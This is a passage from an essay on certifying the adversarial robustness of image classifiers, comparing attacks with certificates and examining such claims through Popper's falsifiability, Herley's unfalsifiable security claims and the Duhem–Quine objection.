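An error in distance affects whether an image is judged robust only for some values of ε. Suppose an image's nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.09, but the closest one the attack finds is at 0.11. The attack gives the right result at an ε of 0.05, where the image is robust, and at 0.2, where it refutes the claim. At 0.1, the attack finds no adversarial example within ε, so the image wrongly appears robust. An attack that is 12% off could therefore leave accuracy under attack almost exact or badly inflated, depending on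 how many images have their nearest adversarial example close to ε.

The exact distances also helped prove that a defence, adversarial training, increased robustness. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, it raised the average true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Attacks alone could not have shown this, because the trained network's adversarial examples might just have been harder to find. The proof covers only this tiny network and these images.

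Certificates can be less accurate than attacks as estimates of robustness. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small networks without robust training, the best certified max-norm distance was less than half the true one. For example, an image that was robust up to 0.1 might be certified only up to 0.04.

### Short counterexamples and long proofs

Computational complexity partly explains why gaps persist. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a perturbation set contains an adversarial example is in NP, because the example itself is the proof and running the network once checks it.

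*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that finding an adversarial example is an NP-complete problem. A fast method for it would therefore yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Here "fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, any attack that always finishes quickly must miss adversarial examples on some networks.

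"Is the network robust on this input?" is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped. The class of NP problems reversed this way is called coNP. If every robust input had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, robustness would belong to NP as well. Because the original problem is NP-complete, NP and coNP would then be the same class, which most computer scientists also doubt. So unless NP equals coNP, some robust inputs have no short proof in any format, and a better verifier can't change that.

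The list of cases that branch and bound checks is a proof of this kind, and it can be exponentially long. A counterexample may be just as hard to find, but it is only a single image.

Weng and colleagues proved that, in the ℓ1 norm, no fast method can guarantee a certified distance within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every ReLU network with n units, unless P = NP. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the input values. The theorem rules out, for example, a fast method whose certified distance is always at least half the true one. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2, but this only gives a sense of scale because the theorem concerns networks that grow without limit. The theorem doesn't cover the max norm, and it describes the worst case. On small networks, the certified distances from their own fast methods were typically within a factor of two or three of the true distance.

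### The limit of linear relaxations

Many fast verifiers are also limited because they relax each unit separately. In the earlier example m = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x between −1 and 1, linear bounds gave m ≥ 0, which isn't enough for a certificate. Choosing different lines wouldn't help, because even the tightest linear relaxation of each unit allows its output at x = 0 to be anything from 0 to 0.5. The first unit can then be 0 while the second is 0.5, which makes the margin 0.

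Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of verifiers shares this limit. They then computed the best bound that any member of the family could give on real networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster. The table compares this bound with a fast method from the same family and with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which was limited to an hour per image. All figures are shares of MNIST test images.

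| Training | ε | Failures found | Unproved: exact solver | Unproved: best relaxation | Unproved: fast relaxation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Linear relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained with PGD attacks, at least 27% of the images (61.59 − 34.37) are robust, but no verifier in the family can prove it. More computing power wouldn't help these verifiers much, since the best relaxation gained only about ten points over the fast one. Semidefinite relaxations and branch and bound are outside the family, so the barrier doesn't apply to them.

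The barrier hardly matters in the last row, because training had already made that network suitable for this kind of proof. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy cases, and training can produce them. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLU units at an ε of 0.1. An average of 121 units could have either sign within a perturbation set in the network trained against a linear relaxation, compared with 546 in the one trained with PGD attacks. Verification took 3.52 seconds per image for the relaxation-trained network and 135.74 seconds for the PGD-trained one.

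A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, also trained against a linear relaxation, left only 0.31% of the images undecided at an ε of 8/255. But it was of little use, because it labelled 27.07% of unaltered images correctly.

### Comparing bounds for the same model

For CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 73.71% and the best certified accuracy is 40.39%. These figures belong to different models, so the difference of about 33 points doesn't measure any single model's gap. The certified figure is for SortNet, which labels 54.84% of unaltered images correctly, so its gap can't exceed 14.45 points. The model with 73.71% accuracy under attack has no listed certified figure, so its gap is unknown.

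Papers that report both bounds for one model are more informative. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) does so for an attacker who can overwrite a patch covering 2.4% of a picture. The defence, PatchCleanser, classifies many copies of the picture with different parts masked out. The paper compares ordinary training with training on masked pictures:

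| Network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide CNN | Ordinary | 1.7% | 72.8% | 71.1 points |
| Wide CNN | Masked pictures | 53.5% | 80.9% | 27.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 4.8% | 74.6% | 69.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | Masked pictures | 60.0% | 85.7% | 25.7 points |

Most of the change came from the lower bound. The upper bounds are weak because the patches were designed to fool each network without the defence. A patch aimed at the complete system might do much more damage, so part of the remaining gap may be due to the weakness of the attack.

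De Palma's two CIFAR-10 networks show a similar contrast at an ε of 2/255. The gap was about 6 points for the network with certified training and about 72 points for the adversarially trained one.

### Whether certification is worth its cost

Certified training narrows the gap but usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the guarantee is worth it.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) argues that certification is still worthwhile, mainly because accuracy under attack depends on which attacks exist at the time, while a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A fast certifier can also run on every input after deployment, so that the system rejects inputs it can't certify or passes them to a person. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause rejections on purpose.

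They also argue that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. If images with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, then some classifier is perfectly accurate, perfectly robust and easy to certify from its Lipschitz constant. They accept that such a classifier may be hard to learn and need a larger network. Their formal guarantee also assumes that the correct label never changes within ε. In the human tests described earlier, that assumption failed for at least a fifth of the MNIST digits at an ε of 0.3, though it is much safer for smaller changes. They call Lipschitz certification the most promising approach, but some of them build Lipschitz certifiers themselves.

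The paper acknowledges three objections: companies deploy vulnerable models anyway, few of them use certified defences, and real attackers need not stay within a small distance of the original image. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, add that certificates can give non-experts a false sense of security. Changes that people can't notice may still fall outside the certified radius, and an already altered image can receive its own certificate. They also show that an attacker can use published certificates to find smaller adversarial examples, and recommend keeping certificates confidential.

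The worry about non-experts seems the stronger of these objections, although developers could reduce it by always stating the radius and what it excludes. Keeping the certificates secret would help only against attackers with limited access, since anyone who has the network can usually compute them. None of these smaller adversarial examples refutes a certificate, because they all lie outside the certified radius.

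The accuracy lost to certified training is hard to measure. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that papers usually report one setting of a training method, although each method can trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy to different degrees. They searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. For most methods they found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, so part of the apparent loss comes from poor tuning. But they also found that recent progress was smaller than papers had claimed, especially at larger ε. They conclude that no method is best everywhere and that users should choose according to which accuracy matters more to them.

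The choice between De Palma's two networks depends on how many inputs are attacked and whether the user trusts AutoAttack. Suppose that a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker who finds every adversarial example. A user who counts only what has been proved would combine ordinary and certified accuracy, scoring the first network, which had adversarial training, at 88.23(1 − p) + 1.2p and the second, which had certified training, at 81.55(1 − p) + 64.4p. The second is better once p exceeds about 10%. A user who trusts AutoAttack would replace 1.2 with 73.26 and 64.4 with 70.71, and would prefer the first network at every p.

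The proofs give almost no evidence about which of these users is closer to the truth. The first network's robust accuracy is below the second's guaranteed 64.4% only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 9% of the images. That seems unlikely for an adversarially trained network at such a small ε, since later attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures for such networks only slightly. Most undecided images also turned out to be robust in the networks that Tjeng and colleagues settled, but those networks were small and may not be typical. The first network is therefore probably the better choice for most uses, though the second makes sense for a user who expects frequent attacks and can't risk being wrong about that 9%.

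## How far Popper's asymmetry describes the gap

Tjeng and colleagues settled 171 previously undecided inputs for one network and proved 144 of them robust. According to Popper, no law of nature can have such a proof, because observations can refute a law but never verify it. Like a law, a pointwise robustness claim begins with "for all", so either the two differ in some important way or Popper's argument has a gap.

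### Strict and numerical universality

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compares two statements:

- Every harmonic oscillator (roughly, anything that vibrates like a weight on a spring) always has at least a certain energy.
- No human being now living on Earth is taller than eight feet.

Formal logic treats the two statements alike, but the statement about people covers only a finite number of them. Given enough time, an investigator could measure everybody and replace the statement with billions of separate ones, one per person. Popper calls it numerically universal and counts it as a kind of singular statement. The statement about oscillators covers an unlimited number of objects across all places and times, so no list of measurements could replace it. Popper calls it strictly universal. He admits that argument can't settle whether the laws of nature are strictly universal,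 and proposes to treat them that way by convention.

A strictly universal statement contains no proper names. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (Nielsen, 2015) explains that a description in general terms always picks out a kind of thing, even if only one example exists, so a speaker who means one particular thing needs a name or a word like "this". A statement about everyone now leaning out of a window in Copenhagen is therefore singular in Popper's sense, even though it uses the word "everyone".

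One exception refutes a strictly universal statement, but verifying it would mean searching the whole world, past and future. One white raven verifies the existential statement "there are white ravens", but no observation can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere.

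Popper adds that the logic itself is symmetrical, since "not all ravens are black" means the same as "there is a raven that is not black". The asymmetry comes from the evidence scientists use to test theories, which consists of reports of what happened at particular places and times. Such a report can contradict a universal statement, but no number of reports can prove one.

### Matching the terms

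Popper compares laws of nature to prohibitions. He restates the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine". The pointwise claim can likewise be stated as "there is no adversarial example in B(x)". An adversarial example is the forbidden object, and an attack that finds nothing is a test that the claim has survived. As with any corroboration, the value of such a test depends on its severity. Popper's scheme has no counterpart to a certificate, which proves the claim.

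An adversarial example is also a refutation only if it contradicts a claim. Herley and van Oorschot complain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that papers on attacks often don't state which hypothesis the attack tests. Nobody believes that an ordinary, undefended network is robust, so another image that fools one doesn't refute anything.

Popper counts a theory as falsified only when somebody has found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, so a few stray observations are not enough. His example is a report of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which would refute "all ravens are black". The biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how many times somebody must actually reproduce an effect. Popper answered that in some cases nobody has to, as long as other people could check it in principle. A visitor who arrives to find that the ravens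 have died must decide from witnesses and documents whether to believe the report.

A stored adversarial example meets this demand better than the ravens do, because anyone can copy the file and run the network on it as often as they like. But someone has to keep the network as well as the image. If a company offers a classifier only as an online service and later replaces it, a critic who fooled the old version is in the same position as the visitor at the zoo, with only logs and screenshots as evidence. Mądry's group avoided this problem in its public challenges by fixing each network and releasing its weights.

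### Why a certificate is possible

For ordinary image files, the pointwise claim covers a finite list. At an ε of 8/255, the perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. Because the claim also concerns one particular network and one particular image, it is numerically universal, and Popper accepts that people may infer such statements from singular ones if they have "enough time". Checking every image here would take far too long, though. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

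Because the list is finite, the claim is decidable in principle, but a verifier never goes through the list. Many certificates cover every real number within the limits, which makes B(x) infinite. Certificates are possible because the network is a known function, whose weights and the rules of arithmetic determine its answer to every x′. A verifier can therefore work from the weights instead of running the network on each input.

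Popper intends his distinction for statements about the world, but mentions that it could also apply to mathematics and gives two examples. "Every natural number has a successor" covers infinitely many numbers, while "All numbers between 10 and 20 are divisible, except 11, 13, 17 and 19" covers a short list. Mathematicians can prove both, and the first is no harder to prove, because its proof doesn't examine the numbers one at a time. The pointwise claim about a network with fixed weights is a statement of this kind.

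Certificates are consistent with Popper's view. He denied that observations can verify a law, and a certificate isn't a collection of observations. His asymmetry still describes the position of a tester who can only send images to a classifier and read the labels. One wrong label refutes the robustness claim, but the tester could never collect enough correct labels to establish it. Randomized smoothing can partly get around this limit because it doesn't need the weights. But its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and assumes that the service doesn't change between queries.

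Whether a claim is mathematical or factual can depend on how its terms are read. Popper makes this point with the word "pasteurized", which may mean either "treated as Louis Pasteur advised" or "heated to 80 degrees Celsius for ten minutes". Only the second definition avoids a proper name. Likewise, "the classifier in this hospital's scanner" refers to a particular object, while "the function with these weights" is a mathematical description that any number of machines could fit. A certificate proves something about the function, but finding out whether the scanner computes that function requires examining the scanner.

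A known function also makes critics' claims testable. A certificate for B(x) refutes the existential statement "B(x) contains an adversarial example that nobody has found yet", whereas Popper would call an isolated existential statement about the world at large irrefutable. A critic who says only that somebody will break a defence sooner or later, without specifying a perturbation set or a date, makes a claim that no result could refute.

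Proving a pointwise claim can still take much more computation than refuting it. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, while a verifier may run on one image for ten minutes or more without reaching a conclusion. Unless NP equals coNP, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness.

But proving a robustness claim can take less work than refuting it. A Lipschitz certifier needs little more than the network's ordinary output, while the search for a counterexample can take years, as it did for some images in the MNIST challenge. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. No similar step would help prove a law of nature, because better equipment doesn't bring anyone closer to having observed the whole universe.

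### Where the asymmetry returns

Many claims that matter to users are not about a known function and a stated set:

| Claim | Can counterexamples refute it? | Can anybody prove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network with these weights gives the label y to every image in B(x) | Yes, one is enough | Yes, from the weights |
| Robust accuracy on these 10,000 images is at least 60% | Yes, with failures on 4,001 images | Yes, with certificates for 6,000 images |
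| This deployed system will never mislabel an altered image | Yes, one is enough | No |
| Every model that this method produces, on any dataset, has a robust accuracy of at least 50% at a stated ε | Yes, with one model that falls short | Not from any number of successful models |
| At least 95% of all images of this kind are robust | Not strictly | Not strictly |

The claim about the deployed system covers images that don't exist yet, from attackers who haven't chosen their methods. It also covers everything between the camera and the final label, including software updates. If the developer added an end date, such as 31 December, the claim would be numerically universal, and an observer who noticed every error could settle it on that day, though too late for somebody deciding in January whether to buy the system. Without an end date, observation could never confirm the claim.

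Herley and van Oorschot blame much confusion in computer security on mixing up deductive and inductive claims. Pythagoras' theorem is deductive. It follows from the axioms of geometry, so no observation can contradict it. "All swans are white" is inductive, a generalization from the swans people have seen, and one black swan refutes it. The theorem is certain only for things that satisfy the axioms, and whether a real field or building does is an empirical question.

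The same applies to a proof that a system is secure. Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had already proved a variant of the protocol secure. The attackers sent small pieces of encrypted text and learned a little about the contents each time from how the receiving computer reacted to errors. The theorem was still true of its mathematical model, but the model ignored differences between those reactions, which the attackers could see.

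Herley and van Oorschot object to the phrase "provable security" because "provable" is a mathematical term, while "secure" makes people expect protection from real attacks. "Certified robustness" can mislead in the same way, since a buyer may take it as a promise about a product when the certificate covers only a function and a perturbation set. Even when a certificate is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, rounding can make the running program give a different answer.

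They still find proofs useful for concentrating doubt on the assumptions. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public line, depends on a few well-understood assumptions. After reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it, Adrian and colleagues could use that short list to work out where the weakness might lie. An investigator of a certified classifier would first check whether the program matches the analysed network and whether the attacker stayed inside the perturbation set.

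Böhme thinks security researchers can overcome this division between formal and real systems. In his view, each successful attack shows where the formal model differs from the real system, and researchers can reduce the difference by correcting the model and attacking again. One of his examples is Markup, a picture editor that Google released with Android 9 in 2018. When a user cropped a photograph, Markup only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left it in the file. Security researchers discovered this in 2023, and it became obvious only then that somebody should have checked whether cropping deletes the data. A developer who proves robustness to small pixel changes can overlook rotations in the same way.

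Böhme's procedure should produce better models, but nobody using it can tell whether the latest correction was the last one needed. He advises against treating any security mechanism as conclusively effective. His method is a sensible way to work under Popper's asymmetry, but "resolving" the division seems too strong a description.

Some guarantees about future inputs have proofs. Tobler and colleagues proved that whenever their certifier accepts an input, the exact network's label doesn't change within ε of it. The proof covers infinitely many possible inputs, but the guarantee is conditional. It doesn't establish how many future inputs the certifier will accept, or whether their labels will be correct. The smoothing theorem similarly holds for every classifier, regardless of its training data or method, but only experiments can show whether a given method produces classifiers with useful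 accuracy.

### Claims that a defence is necessary

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from a related asymmetry. People can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but they can't observe that it is secure, because a system that has never failed may fail tomorrow.

Let Y be the set of systems that will never suffer harm. An observer can learn that a system is outside Y, but never that it is in Y. To say that a measure X is necessary for security is to say that every system in Y uses X. Refuting this would require showing that some system without X is in Y, which no observation can do. The claim that X is sufficient, however, can be refuted by observing one system that uses X and still suffers harm.

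Herley writes that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the rule that a secure password must be longer, because someone could still guess his password.

He argues that security advice therefore accumulates. A new attack can justify another measure, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. The rules can become impossible to follow. Having a separate random password for each of 100 accounts, at a modest 40 bits each, would require a user to memorize 4,525 random bits, which is like learning 1,362 digits of π.

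The same problem affects a claim such as "a classifier needs adversarial training to be secure". If "secure" means that nobody will ever fool the classifier, no observation could refute the claim. It becomes testable once "secure" has a stated meaning, such as a robust accuracy above 90% on the MNIST test images at an ε of 0.1. That version is false, because the network whose exact robust accuracy Tjeng and colleagues determined scores 95.62%, and its developers trained it against a linear relaxation, not on attacked images. The refutation depends on certificates, because attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy and so cannot show that any network exceeds 90%.

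A certificate is an exception to Herley's asymmetry only for the stated goal. Herley allows that when defenders write down specific goals, people can check whether a system meets them, and claims about what is necessary to meet them become falsifiable. He then asks whether meeting the goals is necessary or sufficient for avoiding harm. An attacker can refute the claim that it is sufficient by doing something the defenders hadn't considered, but the claim that it is necessary remains unfalsifiable.

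So we can test whether a network needs a certain kind of training to be robust at 8/255, but not whether a company needs a classifier that is robust at 8/255. Companies that use vulnerable classifiers without trouble are in the same position as Herley with his password. Their good record is some reason to doubt that they need more protection, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

Herley finds a similar difference among the assumptions behind a formal proof. An assumption about what attackers can't do is falsifiable, because a successful attack exposes the mistake. If a developer assumes that nobody will change a pixel by more than 8/255, one larger change that fools the system refutes the assumption. An assumption about what attackers can do isn't falsifiable, because an attacker who hasn't used an ability may still have it. A developer who wrongly assumes that attackers know every weight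 and control every pixel would never find out from experience. The mistake still does harm, because certified training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Weaker claims, such as "This measure improves security", are also hard to refute, because supporters can explain away a lack of visible benefit. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers' experience unless the ship sinks. As a partial remedy, he proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. Robustness researchers do this when they fix ε and a set of attacks. If the measure makes no difference to accuracy under those conditions, the claim that it helps there has failed.

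### Percentages over a population

Enough counterexamples or certificates can settle a percentage claimed for a test set, because the set is finite. A percentage claimed for all images of some kind is a statement about probability, and Popper argues that such statements can be neither verified nor falsified. For example, a fair coin is extremely unlikely to land heads a thousand times in a row, but it can, and in a long enough series of tosses it almost certainly will. Such a run therefore doesn't contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

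Suppose a developer claims that at least 95% of all images of some kind are robust, and an evaluator finds checked counterexamples for 600 images in a random sample of 10,000. If the true figure is exactly 95%, about one in 220,000 such samples would contain 600 or more failures. The result would be strong evidence against the claim, but the claim could still be true.

Popper grants that physicists reject probability hypotheses on evidence of this kind, and asks what justifies this. He proposes a methodological rule that scientists should not explain a reproducible effect as a series of accidents. The molecules of a gas might by chance all gather in one part of a container for a moment, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again. So the evaluator should draw a second random sample to check whether the result can be reproduced. If the claim is true, the chance of 600 or more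 failures in both samples is at most about one in 50 billion. An evaluator who gets this result again should reject the claim, although logic alone doesn't require it.

To apply the rule, an evaluator must still decide how improbable is too improbable. Popper shows that the exact cut-off hardly matters for a gas, because a gas has so many molecules, but it matters more for test sets. If the true figure is 95%, a sample of 10,000 contains 550 or more failures about 1.2% of the time. An evaluator who saw 550 failures would reject the 95% claim at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Evaluators should choose the level before they see the sample.

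Certificates can't verify the 95% figure either. Even if every sampled image had one, the sample might by chance have missed a large group of vulnerable images. Popper's asymmetry therefore doesn't hold for population percentages, because a sample can count heavily for or against such a claim but can't strictly prove or refute it. The asymmetry does hold if the developer claims that every image of that kind is robust, since one failure refutes that claim. If the population is finite and available, such as the photographs in a museum's archive, an evaluator could avoid the uncertainty by testing every image.

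### How much blame the other assumptions can take

A well-known objection to Popper comes from the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and conditions. When a prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, so a defender of the hypothesis can always blame an assumption.

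Popper accepts that if a prediction p follows from a system t, and p is false, then t is false, but this doesn't identify the faulty part of t. Scientists have to guess which part it is, and sometimes it is an assumption that everybody considered harmless. Popper's example is the idea of simultaneity, which Einstein had to change.

For a checked adversarial example, t is unusually short. The prediction is that the network will give this file the label y. Besides the pointwise claim, it depends on these assumptions:

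- **The file lies in B(x).** Anybody can confirm this with one subtraction for each colour value.
- **The program is the network that the claim describes.** If the developer has published a digest of the model file, a comparison settles this. Without one, a dispute is possible.
- **The computer ran the program correctly.** A run on another machine tests this. Doubt remains mainly for images so close to the boundary between two labels that rounding changes the answer.
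- **The label y is correct.** The claim as worded doesn't need this assumption if it takes y from the dataset. Anyone who calls the network's answer a real mistake does need it, and at a large ε only human judges can support it.

An astronomer who tests a theory of planetary motion has to trust the telescope, corrections for the atmosphere, and a theory of light. A developer faced with a counterexample to a pointwise robustness claim has far fewer other assumptions to blame, and can rule out most of them in a few minutes.

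Popper admits that logic can't stop people from rescuing a theory, so he proposes rules against it. A new assumption should make the theory more testable. Anyone who changes a definition has produced a new system and must test it again. Anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment must answer it with another experiment, not with the hope that future work will explain the result.

By these rules, a developer who doubts a critic's image should rerun the network on it. The Sabre code with the extra component was a new system, so Carlini was right to attack it afresh. The rules also apply to the condition that people must still read the altered image as y. That condition makes the claim less testable because it excludes some images that could refute it. Under Popper's rule, the condition can't save the original claim, but it can be part of a narrower one, much like the restricted theorem in Lakatos's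 dialogue.

The objection is much stronger against claims about training methods. If a method is supposed to produce robust models and one of its models fails, the developer can blame the step size, the amount of data, an unlucky random start or a bug in someone else's copy of the code. Any of these may be the cause. To keep them from becoming excuses, the developer can publish the training code, the settings and the number of permitted runs with the claim, before anyone attacks the models.
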